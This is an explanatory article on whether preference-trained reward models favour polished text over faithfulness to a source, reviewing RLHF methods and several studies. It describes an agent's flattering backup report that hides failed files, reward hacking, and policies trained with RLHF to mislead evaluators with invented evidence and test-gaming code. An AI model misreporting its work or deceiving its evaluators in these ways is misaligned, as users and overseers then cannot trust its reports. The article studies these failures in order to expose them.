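# Faithfulness to the input and generic text quality in preference-trained rewards

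## Input-dependent tasks and how preference rewards are trained

The accuracy of much language model output depends on a text in the input. A translation has to match the original, a summary has to match its document, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) has to report what its tools returned. Developers train these models partly on preferences. People or other models compare two outputs and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. A reader can tell whether an output is fluent and well organised without looking at the input, but checking whether it matches the input takes more work. Preference training may therefore favour polished text over accurate text, which would harm tasks where accuracy depends on the input.

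### Sources, faithfulness and factuality

The *source* is the part of the input that determines what a correct output may say, such as the text to translate, a document or a tool result. A task is *input-dependent* when the same output can be right for one source and wrong for another. Tasks vary in how much they depend on the input. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that detect errors in generated text, sorts language tasks by how the output's content may differ from the input's. A paraphrase, or a table turned into prose, must keep every detail without adding or changing any. A summary may drop details but must keep the core. A story expands on its input and is expected to invent details.

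*Faithfulness*, or *grounding*, means that the output says only what the source supports and leaves out nothing the task requires. *Factuality* means agreement with the world. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary calling water odorless is factual but unfaithful. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. Some earlier researchers treated the source itself as the "fact", which erases the distinction. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes this problem and adopts two separate terms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still separates them, under the umbrella term "hallucination".

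*Generic quality* is what remains when the reader has no source to look at: fluency, tone, structure, and the impression of completeness.

### The backup report

Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a drive and say how it went. The backup tool returns "status ok, 412 GB saved, 37 files failed". The agent could give a polished answer: "Good news! The backup completed successfully. Every file now has a safe copy, and there is nothing more you need to do." Or it could give a plain one: "412 GB saved. 37 files failed." Either answer is a short *work report*, an agent's account of what it did and found, written for a user, a supervisor or a later agent.

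Faithfulness can fail through contradiction, through unsupported addition and through omission, and the polished answer manages all three. "Every file now has a safe copy" contradicts the tool result. "Nothing more you need to do" is an addition, because the tool returned no advice. The 37 failed files are missing altogether. Xu and colleagues have categories for each of these failures, with sensible conditions attached: an addition counts as an error only where the task requires strict adherence to the input, and an omission only where the task requires a complete account. (They also count ignored instructions and self-contradiction as failures of faithfulness, which is a wider use of the word than the one here.)

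*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) defines a hallucination as a span of words in the summary that the document does not support. A hallucination is intrinsic if it garbles the document's own material and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. This definition misses omissions, which leave no span to mark. If we remove the false and unsupported sentences from the polished answer, "The backup completed successfully" remains. "Status ok" more or less supports that sentence, but the user still does not learn that 37 files have no copy.

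The polished answer looks better to someone who has not seen the tool result. It is friendly, answers the question in full sentences and settles the matter, while the plain answer is curt and a little alarming, and nothing in it shows that 37 is the right number. If the tool had returned "0 files failed", the polished answer would have been essentially right and the plain one false. Each answer has the same wording in both cases, so a rater who cannot see the tool result has no basis for changing the verdict, and the same verdict is wrong in one of the two cases.

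A rater who always chooses the polished answer might still look reliable. If 95 of 100 backups finish without a failed file, this rater is correct 95 times. The five mistakes are on the backups where a file failed and the user needed to know.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Next, they sample two outputs from that model for each prompt, collect a preference between them, and use these preferences to train a *reward model*, which scores an output for a given input. Finally, they train the *policy*, the model that produces the outputs, to get high scores from the reward model.

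A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects preferences to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, including any source, $y_c$ for the chosen output, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P$ over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of the outputs raters chose relative to those they rejected. If raters keep choosing the polished backup report, its score climbs above that of the plain one.

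The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes no probability. Each comparison also holds the prompt fixed, so the rater compares two answers to the same tool result and never judges one answer against two different tool results. A reward can therefore fit the data well without making much use of $x$. Wherever the outputs alone predict the choice, a function of the outputs alone fits the data just as well.

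A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, also describes generative reward models, which write a critique of the output. These are often general-purpose language models prompted to score or compare outputs, commonly called *judges*. Judges increasingly supply the preferences as well. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most popular preference datasets for direct fine-tuning now get their labels from a strong model. In two recent datasets, the "chosen" output comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the "rejected" output from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, without any comparison of the answers. The larger model is presumably both more faithful and more fluent, so these pairs do little to separate faithfulness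 from fluency.

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do much the same job as the evaluation metrics researchers use to grade systems. Both score generated text, yet by Gehrmann's count, citations between the two fields make up less than a tenth of the total. Metrics tend to be more specialised, and some measure little besides how well a text matches its source. A *quality estimation model* scores a translation against its source, without a human reference translation. A *checker* decides whether a given text supports a given sentence. A general reward model has to use a single number to score responses to every kind of request, and faithfulness is at best one component of that number.

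### From the reward to the policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic way to train a policy on reward scores. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and another model, the value function, predicts that score at each token (a word or piece of a word). The *advantage* is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by a set fraction.

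Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two polished backup reports score 1.5 and two plain ones score 0.5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the polished reports get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. Scores of 1.01 and 0.99 would give the same advantages. A small difference in reward for polish can therefore push the policy as hard as a large one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert describes, drops the division by the standard deviation.

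*Best-of-n* selection doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates $n$ outputs, the reward model ranks them, and the user gets the top one. This still strongly favors outputs that the reward model scores highly. If a policy generates the polished report only one time in ten and the reward model scores it highest, best-of-16 returns it about 81% of the time. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the top-ranked outputs, a method known as rejection sampling.

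Reinforcement learning usually comes with a restraint, the *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

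where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where the scores are most trustworthy. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either backup report and the polished one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes the polished report 2.7 times as often as the plain one; with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. The penalty charges for distance from the old model. It does not charge for distance from the tool result, and a reference model that already tends to write "completed successfully" makes that phrase cheap. Many developers now turn the penalty off altogether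 when they train models to reason, Lambert reports.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same closed form and removes the separate reward model. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, given the same prompt. For the optimal policy, the closed form makes the reward equal to $\beta \log \rho(y)$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula both outputs share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the loss for each pair contains only the policy and the reference model:

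$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r)]\big)$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the stored pairs. The reward is now implicit in the policy's probabilities, but it comes from the same comparisons, so any preference for polished text in the data carries over.

### Reward hacking and the test of a reward

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a policy can raise its score without giving them more of it, which is called *reward hacking*. Lambert mentions answers that score well for being long and confident without being more helpful, and stranger cases in which the policy repeats rare tokens that happen to raise the score. When rewards counted the words shared with a reference text, as Gehrmann recounts, hacking produced clumsy, non-fluent sentences that anyone could spot, but a confident backup report that omits the failures is much harder to spot.

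Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human labellers, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and optimised against the proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-n. Optimising the proxy too far can lower the gold score. A post on the results, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, adds that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance, so it limits optimisation more than it corrects it. Lambert is more hopeful about the penalty, but the measurement deserves more weight, although it comes from one synthetic setting.

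When this design is applied to input-dependent tasks, the gold model and the proxy may both give too little weight to the source. Their scores can then rise together while the policy's reports get worse. Does a reward learned from preferences give higher scores to reports that match the source, and how can this be tested?

The backup example can be tested by scoring both reports with "37 files failed" in the tool result, scoring them again with "0 files failed", and comparing the polished report's lead over the plain one in each case. The test compares leads because $c(x)$ can shift a single report's score for reasons unrelated to whether the report matches the tool result. If the lead stays the same, the preference for this pair comes entirely from the *prompt-free reward*, the part of a reward that depends only on the response. A *source-aware reward*, one built to depend on how the output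 relates to the source, should reverse the lead. A reward could also fall between these two, with a lead that shrinks when files fail but stays positive. Such a reward responds to the source, but a policy trained on it would still learn to write that the backup completed successfully.

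## How a reward model can learn to neglect the input

A reward model can fit its training data well even if it favours the polished backup report whatever the tool returned. Suppose 95 of 100 backups have no failed files, and the raters read every tool result and always choose correctly. They pick the polished report for those 95 backups and the plain one for the other five. A reward model that ignores the tool result has to give the polished report the same lead every time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that lead is ln 19, or about 2.9 points, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the raters pick the polished report. The average loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model with no preference and zero for a perfect one. The model therefore achieves about 71% of the possible reduction in loss without using the tool result.

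The five exceptions still affect training. At the best fixed lead, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is 19 times as large for each exception as for an ordinary pair. In this toy case the wording never varies, so the model can only tell the exceptions apart by the tool result. Real preference data give it other ways to fit them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the space of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so nearly every training pair is distinct. If each response occurs in only one pair, a function of the responses alone can rank every pair correctly by giving each chosen response a high number and each rejected one a low number. The loss goes to zero as the numbers move apart.

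A network may not find such a function, since it has to build one from features of the text, but the loss does not rule it out. The model can arrive at one by learning features that winning responses share, such as length, and by memorizing the pairs that break the pattern.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for signs of both. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair in 20 subsets and missing from five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the correct choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages were 0.95 and 0.40, the score would be 0.55, and the models would have learned little about such pairs in general.

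The researchers did this for two datasets of conversations between people and chat models, one with about 58,000 pairs and the other with 137,000. They described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and compliance with the request, and checked which differences between the two responses predicted the scores. On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when people had preferred the longer or more complex response. When people had preferred the shorter or simpler one, the reward models tended to get the pair right only after training on it. Similarly, they generalized to pairs in which people preferred a compliant answer, but had to memorize those in which people preferred a refusal. In the smaller dataset, whose responses came from 21 chat models, the reward models also learned which chat models people usually liked and memorized the pairs in which people preferred the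 response from the less popular one.

A reward model trained on backup reports could fail in the same way. It would learn that complete, friendly reports win, memorize the few training cases in which a curt one won, and apply the general rule when scoring a report on the next failed backup.

Reward models also memorize pairs that are not exceptions. The pairs with the highest memorization included many easy ones, in which the rater strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models lower their loss easily by widening the score gap on pairs they already rank correctly.

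The study is also limited as evidence about neglected inputs because it never deleted or changed a prompt, and its feature analysis shows associations, not causes. Its conclusion that these reward models cannot yet judge quality that depends on context is reasonable, but it is an inference from the shortcuts.

### Splitting the reward in two

Mao and colleagues set out to measure how much of a reward comes from the response alone. They write the reward as a sum of a *prompt-related* part $r_1$ and a prompt-free part $r_2$:

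$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Because only differences between scores matter, they apply the same split to the gap between two responses, $\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. This gap is the sum of a prompt-related gap $\Delta r_1$ and a prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$, and only $\Delta r_1$ can change with the prompt.

On its own this split settles nothing, because any amount can move from one part to the other. Mao and colleagues choose the split with conditions from information theory. The preference that $r_1$ produces must carry no information about the preference the whole reward has on average over prompts, and $r_2$ must carry only information of that average kind. A useless split still satisfies both conditions: make one gap infinitely large and the other infinitely negative, so that each part always gives the same answer. They exclude it by requiring the preferences from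 $r_1$ to be as uncertain as possible over the dataset. They then prove that a solution is the value of $\Delta r_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1,y_2)}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$\Delta r_2$ is the amount to subtract from the gap under every prompt so that the two responses are equally likely to win on average.

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts. Subtracting 1 from each gap leaves 2, 0 and −2, which correspond to preference probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. These average exactly one half, so the prompt-free gap is 1 and the prompt-related gaps are 2, 0 and −2. Under the third prompt, the second response scores higher despite a one-point disadvantage that has nothing to do with the prompt.

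A computer can find the handicap by binary search, because the average probability always falls as the handicap rises. If rewards range from −3 to 3, the search starts with the interval from −6 to 6 and tries the midpoint, 0. The average probability there is 0.65, which is above one half, so the handicap must be larger and the interval becomes 0 to 6. The next midpoint, 3, gives 0.21, which is too low, so the interval becomes 0 to 3. Further halving narrows the interval around 1. The procedure needs only extra scores from the existing reward model, not a second model.

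In this example the plain average of the gaps is also 1, but the average and the prompt-free gap can differ a lot. If the first gap rises from 3 to 10, the average rises to 3.3, while the prompt-free gap rises only to about 1.35. Mao and colleagues give an extreme case against averaging the rewards themselves. One response scores a million points under one prompt in a thousand and loses by one point under all the others. Its average reward is about 1,000 times its rival's, although the rival wins under 99.9% of prompts. The handicap method gives a gap of about one point in the rival's favour, which describes how the two responses compare much better.

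Choosing which prompts to average over is harder. In principle, the average should cover the prompts that could have produced these two responses, weighted by how likely each prompt is. Researchers who have the model that wrote the responses can compute those weights. For ordinary datasets, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight among randomly drawn prompts.

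This shortcut can report a prompt-free gap even when the reward's preference depends entirely on the prompt. If the gap between two responses is 4 under the true prompt and 0 under every random one, and the true prompt has a weight of one half, the method reports a prompt-free gap of 2. With four random prompts and equal weights for all five prompts, it reports 0.8. This number is useful for comparing pairs under the same settings, but it does not isolate what the response contributes. Mao and colleagues warn that the additive form may not suit every reward model, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

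### Training on the pairs that responses alone get wrong

One method decides which pairs to train on by their prompt-free gap, which is the chosen response's prompt-free score minus the rejected one's. A large positive gap means that the responses alone are enough to identify the chosen one, and a negative gap means that judging by the responses alone would pick the rejected one.

At each step the method draws pairs from the dataset, computes their prompt-free gaps with the current reward model, and applies the usual Bradley–Terry update only to pairs whose gap is below a threshold. The other pairs return to the pool and can be drawn again a limited number of times. The method sorts recent gaps into a low and a high cluster, and the threshold is a moving average of the boundary between them. In the backup data this rule would favour the five cases in which the plain report won, because a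 preference for polish gives them negative gaps.

Mao and colleagues first tested the rule on data taken from a set of human preferences between Reddit responses and deliberately skewed so that the longer response had won in 80% of the pairs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. Average accuracy was 50.6% with ordinary training, about the same as guessing, and 55.8% with the new rule. On the benchmark's hard chat pairs, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so a shortcut still led the model to choose the wrong response in most of them.

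A second dataset from Mao and colleagues is closer to the problem of sources. For half of the original pairs, they added a copy with the same two responses, the opposite label, and one extra sentence in the prompt. That sentence asked for a response as short as possible if the longer response had originally won, and as long as possible if it had not. A reward model whose scores depend only on the responses cannot rank both the original pair and its copy correctly.

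Even so, ordinary training did not teach the reward to use the sentence well. The prompt-free part came to dominate and favoured the responses that had originally lost. Benchmark accuracy fell to 46.4%, from 52.0% with the original data alone. Mao and colleagues blame response length, which they say is enough to predict the twins' labels. That explanation is incomplete, because the extra sentence determines whether the long or the short response should win. Their rule brought accuracy back to 51.6%, but they say it did so by favouring the original pairs. Avoiding most of the damage in this way is a weaker result than teaching the model to follow the sentence.

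The gains were larger on ordinary preference data. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 pairs, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. An alternative method, which adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77%. The policies also improved, with the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 35.8% to 44.7% under best-of-32 selection.

These results support the rule as a training method, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. The rule also concentrates training on pairs the model finds hard, which might help for other reasons. Mao and colleagues did not compare it with a rule that picks pairs by their total gap, and none of the benchmarks measures faithfulness to a source.

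### Deleting and swapping prompts

A more direct way to examine a finished reward model is to remove or replace the prompt and score the same responses again. Mao and colleagues did this with the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two of its training datasets. They recomputed the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses using randomly drawn prompts, and the gaps stayed centred around their original values.

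For this model, the response alone was usually enough to reproduce the preference. The model still might not keep that preference under a prompt that made the other response right. If the prompt is changed from a question about backups to one about pasta, both backup reports are off-topic, and a rater forced to choose might well take the better-written one. A model that had memorized its training pairs would also keep the reward gaps between their responses under any prompt, so the result could differ on new data.

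In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the input of reward models for mathematics. These models learn from correctness labels rather than preferences, so the results bear only indirectly on the argument about Bradley–Terry training. In the main selection test, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picked one. Accuracy averaged 66.5% over four benchmarks with the question and 66.1% without it. The policy scored 64.4% without selection, so the reward model kept about four fifths of its benefit when it could not see the question.

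The effect varied by benchmark. On MATH500, deleting the question raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500. On Minerva Math, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 37.1%, slightly below the result with no selection. With only four solutions to choose from, the average loss was 0.9 points. These results come from one policy and one reward model, and differences this small could easily be noise.

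A maths solution also tends to restate its question, including the numbers, the unknown and the planned calculation. If the question is deleted, the reward model can still recover most of it from the solution, and arithmetic mistakes are visible either way. But a reader cannot recover the 37 failures from a backup report that says "every file now has a safe copy".

Xu and colleagues conclude that the role of understanding the problem is overstated, but their tests that changed the question instead of deleting it make this harder to accept. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones moved the scores more than attaching the solution to a different question did, and deleting the question moved them least. A reward model that ignored the question would have given the same score in all three cases. This one seems to compare the question with the solution when it has both, and to assess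 the solution's internal consistency when it has only the solution. The deletion test supports the conclusion of Xu and colleagues, but the test with changed numbers shows that a model can work without an input and still use it when it is present.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran the broadest set of substitution tests in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select responses across many prompts. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness. For each prompt, they separately averaged a reward model's scores and the human ratings. Across prompts, the two averages correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 for six released reward models. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

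The scorers clearly use the prompt, but this correlation is about the overall quality of the responses to each prompt, whereas a policy learns from differences between those responses. A reward model could use the prompt to predict that responses to a difficult question will generally be poor and still rank those responses by polish.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also paired each response with four random wrong prompts. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, the wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. A response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four wrong ones in 88% to 99% of cases. When they replaced the response with a fixed, generic reply, the original prompt scored highest only about one time in five, the rate expected by chance. The penalty therefore comes from a mismatch between prompt and response, not from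 some prompts producing higher scores regardless of the response.

Their results can also be used to check whether preferences persist after a swap. The last two columns of the table give the slope of score differences against rating differences among responses to the same prompt. A slope of 0.39 means that a response rated one standard deviation higher tends to score 0.39 standard deviations higher.

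| Reward model | Score drop, random prompt | Score drop, sub-question | Slope, own prompt | Slope, random prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 1.15 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 1.26 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-8B | 3.25 | 1.29 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

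The score drops are from HelpSteer2 and the slopes from HelpSteer. For three of the models, between a third and a half of the slope remains under random prompts, and a preference for generic quality could explain that part. For the other three, the slope turns negative, perhaps because a specific, helpful answer to one question looks more obviously wrong when paired with another than a vague answer does. What Mao and colleagues saw in QRM-Llama3-8B is therefore not true of every reward model.

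The dataset also matters. On HelpSteer2, all six slopes stay positive under random prompts, and Tulu 3's slope falls only from 0.30 to 0.23. Tulu 3 also has by far the smallest penalty for a wrong prompt, so it is the most likely of the six models to neglect its input.

The size of the penalty depends on how far the prompt is from the original. A "sub-question", which is close to the original prompt, lowers the reward roughly a third as much as a random prompt does for five of the six models, and about half as much for Tulu 3. Responses scored higher with their own prompt than with the sub-question in only 69% to 79% of cases. Changing one figure in a long tool result is a smaller edit than any of these, and may have an even smaller effect.

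Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared training objectives. They trained reward models from the same base model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and others with regression, which fits each response's rating separately. At 0.6 billion parameters, substituting a random wrong prompt lowered the reward by 1.65 to 2.10 standard deviations across the five Bradley–Terry runs and by 2.27 to 2.68 across the five regression runs.

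The pairwise loss alone does not seem to explain this. Regression on a bare label, 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, reduced the penalty to 0.71, while adding the size of the rating difference to the Bradley–Terry loss raised it to 2.34. Graded ratings seem to matter at least as much as the form of the loss. A bare label does not distinguish a rejected response that fails the task from one that is only slightly worse than the chosen response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also caution that the mathematics of the two losses does not predict the penalty, so the reason for the difference remains open.

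### Changing one detail of the source

Most of these tests replace the whole request with another, so a reward model can do well on them by checking that the response is on the right topic. That check can't distinguish the two backup reports, because both are about the right backup and the difference between them depends on one number in the tool result. In a test closer to this case, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut the earlier turns from 163 conversations, which moved scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. This is encouraging because agents often receive tool results in earlier turns, but a shift in one response's score, up or down, can leave its rank unchanged.

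The earlier test with 37 and 0 failed files is sharper, because it changes one detail of the source and checks whether the preference flips. The general version uses two sources, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in that detail, and two outputs, $y$, which is right for $s$, and $y'$, which is right for $s'$. A reward passes if it scores $y$ above $y'$ given $s$, and $y'$ above $y$ given $s'$. A reward that depends only on the output never passes, and its accuracy is 50% however well it judges prose. Both outputs stay on topic, and neither contains anything that reveals which source is the real one.

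The test also fits the decomposition. With two equally likely sources, the prompt-free gap is the average of the two gaps. If the polished report leads by 2.5 points when no files failed and by 1.5 when 37 did, the prompt-free gap is 2 points, and the source moves it by half a point in either direction. The preference flips only if the source's effect is larger than the prompt-free gap, so this reward would need an effect of more than 2 points.

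The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of outputs. "412 GB saved. 37 files failed" and "412 GB saved. 0 files failed" are almost equally well written, so the prompt-free gap should be close to zero and even weak use of the source will flip the preference. A reward that passes this test could still prefer a polished report to an accurate one. Outputs matched for quality show whether the reward uses the source at all. To test whether that use is strong enough to outweigh polish, a researcher needs to give the better prose to the output that the edit makes wrong.

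None of the three studies closest to this test measured how often a preference flips when a fact in a source changes. Xu and colleagues edited single details, but every solution they scored had been written for the original numbers, so the edit made all of them wrong. They also reported how much the scores changed, not whether the preference did. Mao and colleagues used the right structure, twin pairs with the same two responses and a reversed label, but they edited an instruction about length and measured success on a general benchmark. The sub-questions in *Poolwise* are close variants of real prompts, but they come without a second response that would be right for the variant.

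If a reward fails such a test, the cause may be the labels rather than the training. The calculation with 100 backups assumed that raters read every tool result. If they had skipped the tool results and chosen the polished report all 100 times, a reward whose preference never flips would match their labels exactly. Giving the edited pairs to the raters as well would show whether the neglect began with the labels or with the training.

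## What human and AI raters reward when checking the source is costly

A reward model doesn't learn to penalise errors that its raters miss. Raters have limited time, and their labels favour an accurate report of a tool result over an inaccurate one only if they check the result and catch the error often enough.

### How often raters must notice an error

Suppose raters compare a polished output that contains an error with a plain, correct one. Each rater notices the error with probability $d$. Raters who miss it choose the polished output 70% of the time. Raters who notice it still choose the polished output 20% of the time, perhaps because the error looks minor. These numbers are illustrative. The polished, wrong output then wins a share of comparisons equal to

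$$P = 0.7(1-d) + 0.2d = 0.7 - 0.5d,$$

and the reward gap that best fits the labels is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. At $d = 0.8$ the wrong output wins 30% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.85 points below the correct one. At $d = 0.4$ the two outputs tie and the gap is zero. At $d = 0.2$ the wrong output wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 0.41 points.

Optimisation can magnify a lead as small as 0.41 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started out equally likely to write either output would, at the optimum, write the wrong one about 58 times as often as the correct one.

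Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Majority voting makes things worse, because if three such raters judge independently, the wrong output wins 65% of the time.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others. If a policy makes one kind of error that raters notice 80% of the time and another that they notice 20% of the time, the reward favours the second kind over the first, so training removes the first and encourages the second. The average $d$ of the remaining errors therefore falls, even if the raters are as careful as before.

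### Confident writing and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how far confident writing hides errors from people. They told chat models of the time to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some authoritatively and some cautiously. Crowdworkers, who could not see the instructions about tone, checked the outputs for several kinds of error. One was "inconsistency", which here means misrepresenting information in the request, such as the article to summarise. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves as a more careful standard.

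With refusals excluded, the crowdworkers reported inconsistency in 8.5% of the cautious outputs and 2.6% of the assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Factual errors followed the same pattern. The crowdworkers reported them in 7.1% of cautious and 2.2% of assertive outputs, and the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%.

The researchers' figures come from only about 60 outputs per style, so the assertive outputs may not really have contained more errors. But nothing suggests that they contained fewer, and the crowdworkers still reported less than a third as many inconsistencies in them.

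The crowdworkers did catch gross mismatches. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some responses to a different request, and the workers rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time. This result, like Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests of reward models under random prompts, gives little evidence of whether a rater can spot one wrong detail.

A separate group scored the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusals lowered these scores most, while inconsistency and factual errors lowered them much less. These raters earned 30 pence per pair of outputs, and their median pay was above £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than a minute and a half, which is too short for most people to check two summaries against a news article.

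Raters do penalise unsupported claims in some settings. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected of summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to split each summary into single facts and check them against the post, then estimated which characteristics raters tended to favour. Hallucinated facts were among the least favoured, along with excessive brevity and material off the main topic. Because the method credits a win to every characteristic of the winning summary, it cannot cleanly separate the effect of hallucination from that of other faults in the same summary. The result still fits the noticing model, since Reddit posts are usually short and raters can check summaries of them quickly.

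### How training makes errors harder to notice

If the noticing model is right, a policy trained on such labels will make errors that people find harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter policy chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so evaluators would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one.

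The researchers trained the policy with PPO on two rewards, one based on people's ratings of answers and arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. In a separate programming task, they rewarded the policy for programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators of the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

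The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False positives before training | False positives after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passage questions, untimed ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
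| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, although the policies were correct only slightly more often. When the reward came from untimed ratings, the evaluators' overall error rate on passage questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

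Most individual evaluators got worse, so a few gullible ones do not explain the rise. Paired tests across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, with the weakest result for programming. Reduced effort does not explain the rise either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

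Training changed the kinds of errors the policies made. Before training, the question-answering policy sometimes defended one answer and then argued for the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, it argued more consistently, invented more convincing evidence and picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. The trained programming policy wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set of tests.

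As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the misleading outputs came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models are small and old by today's standards, and the exact rates depend on the time limits. But the same problem can arise whenever a reward misses some errors and the policy can learn to make them.

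### What AI judges reward in the writing

An AI judge can read the whole source every time, but it may still reward the wrong features of the text.

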